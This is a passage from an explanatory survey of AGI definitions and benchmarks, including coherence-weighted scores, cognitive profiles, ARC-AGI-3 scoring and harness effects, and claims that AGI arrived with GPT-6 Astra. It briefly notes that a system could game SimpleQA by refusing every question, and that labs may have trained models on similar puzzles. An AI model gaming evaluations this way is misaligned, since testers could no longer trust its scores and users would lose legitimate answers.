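An average also lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage. They say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation based on the generalised mean:

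M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, and the exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

- With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. The scores add up to 570, so the result is 57%.
- With p = 0.5, each score is replaced by its square root. The roots average about 7.005, and squaring that gives about 49%.
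- At p = 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches, the geometric mean. This is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. One of them is 0, so the result is 0.

Negative exponents are stricter still, and as p falls without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati doesn't pick a single exponent. The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of M(p) divided by the width of that range. Fourati published these results:

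| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The figures for GPT-5 differ slightly from those above because Fourati starts from a total of 58%. The 16% in the middle column arises because Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The result depends heavily on the floor chosen. With GPT-5's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a floor of one millionth gives a geometric mean of 15%, and a floor of one thousandth gives 31%. The coherence-based measure is less sensitive to the floor and would be about 22% without one.

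The coherence-based measure shows how much a single gap matters. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would average 90% but score less than 40% on the coherence-based measure.

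Under any of these means, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. Fourati therefore agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about which systems would be AGI, but differs over how to describe those that fall short. The ordinary average also limits how far one strength can compensate for other weaknesses, since even superhuman mathematics adds at most 10 points.

Fourati defends the stricter approach by arguing that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. These arguments apply better to some domains than to others. A deaf adult would earn few of the points for auditory processing, and a strict mean would pull that person's total towards zero, although deafness doesn't make anyone less generally intelligent. A gap in one domain is evidence against general intelligence only if many other abilities depend on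 that domain. Memory storage probably meets that condition, since someone who can't retain anything new can't learn a job.

Fourati also compares the measure with other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Those scores are closer to the model's 24% on Fourati's measure than to its ordinary average. GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. These comparisons are weak support for the measure, because the percentages measure different things and a benchmark's designers could raise or lower the scores by changing the difficulty of the questions.

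### Profiles instead of a total

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's score in each domain along with its total score. In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues use a profile instead of a total score, showing where a system would rank among people in each of ten cognitive faculties.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

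This list divides the mind differently from the AGI Score. Memory is one faculty instead of three domains, and social understanding is a separate faculty, though it counts for only a few points in the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it across all the faculties, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is no use.

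To build a profile, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability, and the set should include easy and hard tasks in several formats. Developers must not have access to the tasks, so they can't train a system on the answers. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

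Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education for this sample because real situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only by adulthood and sharpen through education. Levels of AGI uses a different reference group, skilled adults. In attention, for example, the two groups would hardly differ because nearly everyone has the skill, but they could differ a great deal in problem solving. A system might solve tax problems better than 90% of adults with a secondary education and still do worse than every accountant, so a strong profile wouldn't by itself show that the system was a Competent AGI.

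Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the human median in one or more faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real-world situations.
- A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many of them.
- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further checks, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

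They don't attach the label "AGI" to any of the three. The middle one is more demanding than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. By the same reasoning, a system just above the median in all ten would match or beat about half the sample in each faculty, but most people would still beat it in at least one of them.

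Nobody can draw up a full profile until suitable tests exist. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests, to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas with the largest gaps. They offered $200,000 in prizes, half for the top two entries in each area and half for the four best overall. Entrants had until 16 April to design tests and try them on leading models, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

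The competition was for designing tests, so it directly produces tasks rather than ratings of models. Profiling a model also requires results from the human sample, and the 2026 paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Hendrycks and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come closer to profiling real systems, but they don't include human percentiles.

The two frameworks could also give different results for the same product. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools, such as web search, from their tests of memory storage. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot's built-in memory feature, which saves notes about a user between sessions, and up to 10 points could depend on this. Burnell and colleagues would count the feature because they evaluate a system together with its built-in tools.

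### Whether human tests work on machines

Both frameworks assume that a task that measures an ability in people measures the same ability in a machine. GPT-4's reading and writing results show how this assumption can fail. The model earned no points for recognising and counting letters but full marks for writing, a combination that would be very surprising in a person. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so GPT-4 had trouble with the individual letters in a word. The letter tasks, which measure an early stage of literacy in children, therefore mostly measured a side effect of how GPT-4 takes in text.

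The pattern puzzles in the reasoning domain have a similar problem. When Khoja and Hiscott compared results on a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher with text descriptions of the puzzles than with pictures. Models also did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic, a change people would hardly notice. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness probably lies more in perception than in reasoning. The AGI Score partly allows for this by marking the word and picture versions separately. But both count toward the reasoning score, so a system that reasons well can still get a low mark for reasoning because it has trouble interpreting images.

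Other tests may be too easy for a machine. One is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in a word such as “green” printed in red. They slow down because they can't help reading the word. Hendrycks and colleagues use the task to test how readily a system finds the names of things, and require a slowdown of less than 90 milliseconds. A program that detected the colour of the pixels without reading the word would show no slowdown, which would reveal little about how well it names things. Similarly, a system could meet the limit on false answers in SimpleQA by refusing every question.

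Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They usually treat a high score on a named benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for credit, and they advise testers to rephrase questions in case a developer trained its model on the originals. They don't use the pattern puzzles as a measure of overall intelligence. They also admit that an AI can compute an image directly, while a person often needs tools to produce one, so they count a system's pictures only as an indirect sign of imagination.

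When a description is open to interpretation, the paper suggests that different people publish their own estimates and let readers decide which are reasonable. This keeps the definition from going out of date along with any particular benchmark. But two careful graders could give the same system different scores, and the paper provides no way to settle which is right.

Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in a profile. They propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one task doesn't determine the result, and publishing the uncertainty of every estimate. They also want to account for randomness, because a system can give very different answers to the same task. These steps would help with problems like the one GPT-4 had with letters, where a different format would have revealed the cause. They would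 help less if every available format relied on an assumption that is true only of people.

### Whether AI has a general factor

A single score would be easier to defend if AI abilities rose and fell together, as human abilities tend to do. In Krakauer's study of 39 language models, a single factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models before reasoning models arrived and 64% afterward.

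Krakauer calculated these shares with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If four tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, this combination accounts for (1 + 3*r*) / 4 of the variation. From March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between his four benchmarks was 0.90, which gives 92.5%. From September 2024 onward, it was 0.43, which gives 57%. The share he measured, 64%, was higher because the correlations were uneven.

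In another analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%. Taken at face value, this means language models have more general intelligence than people, in the psychologist's sense.

Models' scores on different tests can correlate for reasons other than a shared underlying ability. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so their scores rise together, much as height and vocabulary both increase as children age. Overlapping training data could have the same effect. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical factor, which summarises the correlations, from the stronger claim that a single capacity inside the models causes them.

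The decline to 64% is uncertain too. The last period has only four models, so the leading factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor that separates searching deeply for an answer, as reasoning models do, from recalling a broad range of facts, but he says he doesn't have enough data to confirm it. He suggests that researchers talk about the "dimension" of a system's intelligence, meaning the number of separate factors needed to describe it.

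Krakauer also discusses an earlier study, published in 2024, in which Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. They thought "artificial general achievement" described the results better than intelligence did. The scores resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills gained through learning, with little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A year later, GPT-5 earned 70% of the points for on-the-spot reasoning, so the study's conclusion may no longer hold.

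A strong general factor would not rule out a very jagged profile. Krakauer's core benchmarks test general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, mostly through text, and none of them requires a model to hear or to remember an earlier session. Factor analysis also can't use a test on which every system scores zero, because it relies on differences between systems' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so adding that domain would leave the general factor unchanged, however much the missing ability limited the models.

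## Testing whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks

A model can do well on a mathematics or reasoning test because its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. To address this problem, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its “skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks”. The definition accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice.

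### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet treats skill as something intelligence produces. Developers can make a system very skilled at a fixed task without making it very intelligent, either by building in the solution or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. For example, a chess program that has played millions of games will beat someone who learned the rules last week. But if the board gains a ninth column, the person can play on it at once, while the program may need millions of new games.

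In simplified form, each task contributes this much to Chollet's formal measure:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts to practise.
- *Experience* is the useful information that the system gains from practice.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that the practice material doesn't reveal. It is zero if the test only repeats the practice.

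The measure averages these contributions over the *scope*, the set of tasks being considered. Suppose two systems master a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The other has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for the same skill. If the generalisation difficulty were zero, both would score zero, so excellent results on practised tasks don't count as intelligence under this measure.

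The measure has no natural point at which AGI begins. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, sets a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for real tasks. Its terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that length. Chollet therefore designed a practical substitute, a series of puzzle tests now called ARC-AGI.

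The first two versions of ARC-AGI used static grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% from 2019 until 2024. Scores rose sooner on ARC-AGI-2. AI reasoning systems had single-digit scores when ARC Prize (2025) launched it in March 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. The same model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

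Some of this progress may have come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers believe that leading models were trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test.

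### What an ARC-AGI-3 player sees and does

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reflexes give no advantage. A model receives each grid as text, along with a short prompt to win, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning.

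The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They require only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, things can fall and some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already discovered.

In tu93, for example, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a separate experiment that let the model write and run programs. Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, wrote a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

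The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can offset a slightly weak result elsewhere in the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives later levels more weight. In a nine-level game such as tu93, level 1 counts once and level 9 nine times, so a player who finishes only the first six levels can score at most 21/45, or 47%. The final score is the average across all games.

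Players who perform very differently can therefore get similar scores. A player who finished all nine levels with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, while one who matched the baseline on the first four levels and then got stuck would score 22%.

Actions represent experience in Chollet's formula because each one gives the player new information about the game. Time spent thinking between actions is not counted. The test measures how efficiently a system uses experience, but not how efficiently it uses money or computing power. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

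### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 games that it keeps off the public internet. Another 55 are for its competition, and 25 are public. All the scores in the table come from the first set.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
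| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure is a later correction. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize changed its baseline from the second-best human result to one close to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. These changes put Opus 4.6 in the lead.

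An EconoTimes report on 28 October 2026 still gave the same two figures for Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a slightly higher score for an older model, Opus 5, which it says completed every level with the software team's own harness. That score isn't comparable with the official ones, because outside researchers normally have access only to the 25 public games, as *Schema* (2026) explains, and those are easier. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

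The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months could reflect better learning, targeted practice or both. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead in July to stronger reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than it on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of game. Astra came out later still, so it could also have been trained on similar games.

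### What the harness changes

Astra's two scores come from the same games, played under setups that differ mainly in what the model keeps between moves. Models like Astra reason privately before they reply. The Standard harness doesn't preserve this reasoning, so the model has to put anything it will need later in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter does preserve it. When the conversation grows long, it also uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

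OpenAI had objected to the original setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official harness forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again at every move and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

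The effect on Astra was larger. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting. On the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to “none”. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses the Provider Adapter result at “none” to argue that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. The comparable scores, both from the Standard harness, are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

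TNW's headline goes too far, though. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games, so Astra still had to discover every rule. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings on the easier public games, which suggests that most of the remaining difference came from the model.

The argument for the 62.7% figure is that every company's model is tested under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under them, deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also has good reason to distrust special harnesses. In one early experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another game because the strategy the harness supplied didn't carry over.

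The case for 99.9% is that people normally use the model with these memory features turned on. Leaving them on also makes the comparison with humans fairer, because human testers don't forget their thoughts after every key press. Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test a whole system with its built-in tools supports the same figure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He admits that different settings make companies' results harder to compare, and wants companies to report the settings and the cost.

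The 99.9% figure is the better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games in actual use, but 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with models that ARC Prize tested only on the Standard harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result.

Besides poor memory, difficulty perceiving the grids may have contributed to the low scores of early 2026. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test after the April correction, completed every level of all five. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise claims that scores depend more on perception than on planning.

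The designers of ARC-AGI-3 disagree, because Opus 4.6 could play a game well from the same grids once it had the Duke harness. But that harness also let the model run programs to extract information from earlier grids, so it may have helped with perception as well as strategy. The five rebuilt games are a small sample from the easier public set, so they can't settle the question. But they cast doubt on the construct validity of the early scores, which may have partly measured how well a model reads a picture made of numbers.

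### What “100% solvable by humans” means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two members of the public, usually out of about ten, completed each game on their first try. A typical person might not complete them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers completed every level of a game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. The rate ranged from 10 out of 10 people on one game to 2 out of 14 on another. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but the average is only 45% if every game counts equally.

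OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Scores can differ from completion rates because people who got stuck still earned points for earlier levels, while people who finished lost points for extra actions. The estimate is plausible given a completion rate of 42% to 45%, but checking it exactly would require the number of actions in every attempt. OpenAI also had an incentive to report a low human score, since it published the estimate next to its own model's 38.3%.

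For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level, using the slower of the two middle results if the number of people is even. The baseline is therefore well above the average tester's performance. In *momom2's shortform*, forum user momom2 objects that this makes the human score 100% by definition, however many people fail. This is a fair criticism of the slogan "humans 100%, AI below 1%", but it doesn't account for the gap at launch, because the AI score of 0.50% was also far below the average tester's estimated score.

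By September the comparison had reversed, with Astra scoring 62.7% on the Standard harness against an estimated 48% for the average tester, even though Astra's games were harder than the public ones. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the conditions weren't identical. People had at most 30 minutes per game and some gave up early. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes.

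### What a near-perfect score shows

ARC Prize wrote before the launch that “as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI”. Under its definition, a system falls short of AGI if it can't learn simple games as efficiently as people can. But learning all 55 games wouldn't show that a system can acquire every skill a human can.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone and says the model has reached human parity in action efficiency on this test, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and most take people only a few minutes. A trainee nurse, by contrast, has to learn over months from patients, colleagues and mistakes whose effects may appear much later. Astra's notes last for only one game, so the test can't show whether it would still have a skill a week later.

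A more basic dispute is whether learning efficiency is enough to define intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A single series of tests can't rule this out. Private tests in very different formats would provide stronger evidence, if developers had no chance to train models for them.

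The ARC Prize Foundation says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to improve itself repeatedly. Its September announcement doesn't name a successor to ARC-AGI-3 or give a date for one. In March, co-founder Mike Knoop had described plans for a new version every year up to ARC-AGI-5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

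## Claims that AGI has arrived, and whether they can be tested

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize did not call it an AGI. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Others had been saying so about much weaker systems since 2023. They used different definitions, and some gave none.

### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

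In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model tasks unlikely to have appeared in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. J. E. Aguilera Briones observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

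Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do such a wide range of tasks. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still held this view in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks their breadth comes from the training task, since a model can't predict the next word of any text without learning a great deal about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

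Musser points out that human language doesn't work this way, since brain damage can destroy a person's ability to speak but leave their ability to do mathematics and play chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Even if he is right, a model that can attempt any task may not do it well. His claim holds only if AGI requires only breadth, and in that case Astra was not a turning point.

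Two more claims appeared within days of each other in early 2026. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes one from the investment firm Sequoia, which defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia's example was an AI agent that did a recruiter's search in 31 minutes and changed its approach when it hit dead ends. The firm admitted that its definition was imprecise and that agents still fail. Briggs objects that a line fitted through a set of data points also "figures out" answers for numbers outside that set, and nobody calls the line intelligent. Sequoia's definition doesn't exclude the line because it doesn't specify any tasks, reference group or success rate.

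The other claim came from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argued in Nature that current language models already have human-level intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They required breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

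Chen and colleagues used three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had passed the lower two tiers, and they did not require the highest because very few people reach it.

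They answered several objections by comparing models with people. They responded to the objection that models state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories. They responded to the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. Each comparison is fair on its own, but a language model may lack a body, a lasting memory and a reliable grasp of facts all at once, and none of the people in these comparisons lacked all three. Hawking, for example, could learn a new colleague's name and still know it a month later.

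In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues' definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that need intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad, since it would include a good imitation of intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and skill at mathematics or language is a consequence of that capacity.

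A definition can easily meet the charge of circularity by listing its tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does. But no list of tasks would satisfy Feser on the charge about imitation. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks aren't magic, however good they become, because their methods are ordinary. In the same way, he argues, a computer responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better output only makes a better simulation. Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, but Feser would say that his argument doesn't need one, because it is about what kind of process computation is. No test score could settle this dispute, and anyone who defines AGI by capability sides with Chen and colleagues.

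*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because a reader could accept that a model has some general intelligence, as a ten-year-old does, and still deny that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

In March 2026, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World reports that his criterion was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A single hit is weak evidence of general ability, because if 100,000 agents each launched an app with a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time.

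### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Brockman ended the press briefing with those words. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also suggested people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

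Franzen attributes the AGI claim to OpenAI and links it to the charter. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Those materials, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mostly list benchmark results. The claim is therefore better attributed to Brockman.

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester thought Huang's post, which also credited Nvidia's hardware, sounded more like marketing than measurement. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but a claim without a definition can't be checked. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, reached the same conclusion about both men in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointing out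 that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system a genuine advance and was pleased that it wrote down explicit models of how the ARC-AGI-3 games worked, an approach he had recommended for years. He said that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

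By November, the debate had shifted to superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who replied by asking why cars still couldn't drive themselves everywhere when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

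Musk and LeCun relied on different kinds of evidence. A proof that a mathematician and an AI produced together, if correct, shows extraordinary ability in one field, but most definitions of superintelligence require such ability across a wide range of fields. Driving is partly a physical skill, and most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills. In the same month, One Useful Thing judged Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best models available, to be only "almost" AGI.

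### How Astra does against each definition

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. These results include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. For some older tests, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models. The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

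In the table, "not tested" means that nobody has published a verdict from applying the whole definition or test to Astra.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Who reached it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester's competent AGI | Met, barely | Forrester | Builds tools and corrects itself within a session |
| Forrester's independent AGI | Not met | Forrester | Doesn't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a user over months |
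| Breadth alone | Met | Agüera y Arcas, about language models in general | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks | Met | Chen and colleagues, about the models of early 2026 | Passed two of their three tiers of evidence |
| Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Not met | Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, about today's models | Need vast amounts of text and computing power |
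| General intelligence that includes creativity | Not met | Goertzel, after using Astra | Faster than he is, but without a creative spark |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not tested | No one | ARC Prize reports human parity only on its own games |
| OpenAI's charter | Not tested | No one | Brockman and Huang cited no definition |
| AGI Score | Not tested | No one | In August 2026 the published scores covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
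| Levels of AGI | Not tested | No one | No published rating of Astra |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not tested | No one | Legg's negative verdict was about the systems of 2025 |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not tested | No one | No published ruling on the full set |
| Turing's imitation game | Not tested | AGI Society | Cites evidence from earlier GPT models |

The verdicts that AGI has arrived are based on definitions that require breadth, strong results in many subjects, or competence under supervision. The verdicts that it has not arrived are based on expert opinion, in the case of Bach and Goertzel, and on a comparison of the model with a written list of criteria, in the case of Forrester, rather than on formal tests.

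Forrester's rating is the most detailed of these, but much of its evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3. Forrester says Astra went beyond the requirement for tool-building because it wrote new software libraries while it played. ARC Prize observed this in a separate experiment, not in the official runs. Forrester counts Astra as barely able to teach itself, because what it learns disappears at the end of the run. Collaboration is the weakest area. Like other models, Astra can ask what a user wants, but not reliably. Forrester's first stage also requires a system to do related tasks over several days, and games that take people a few minutes can't show that.

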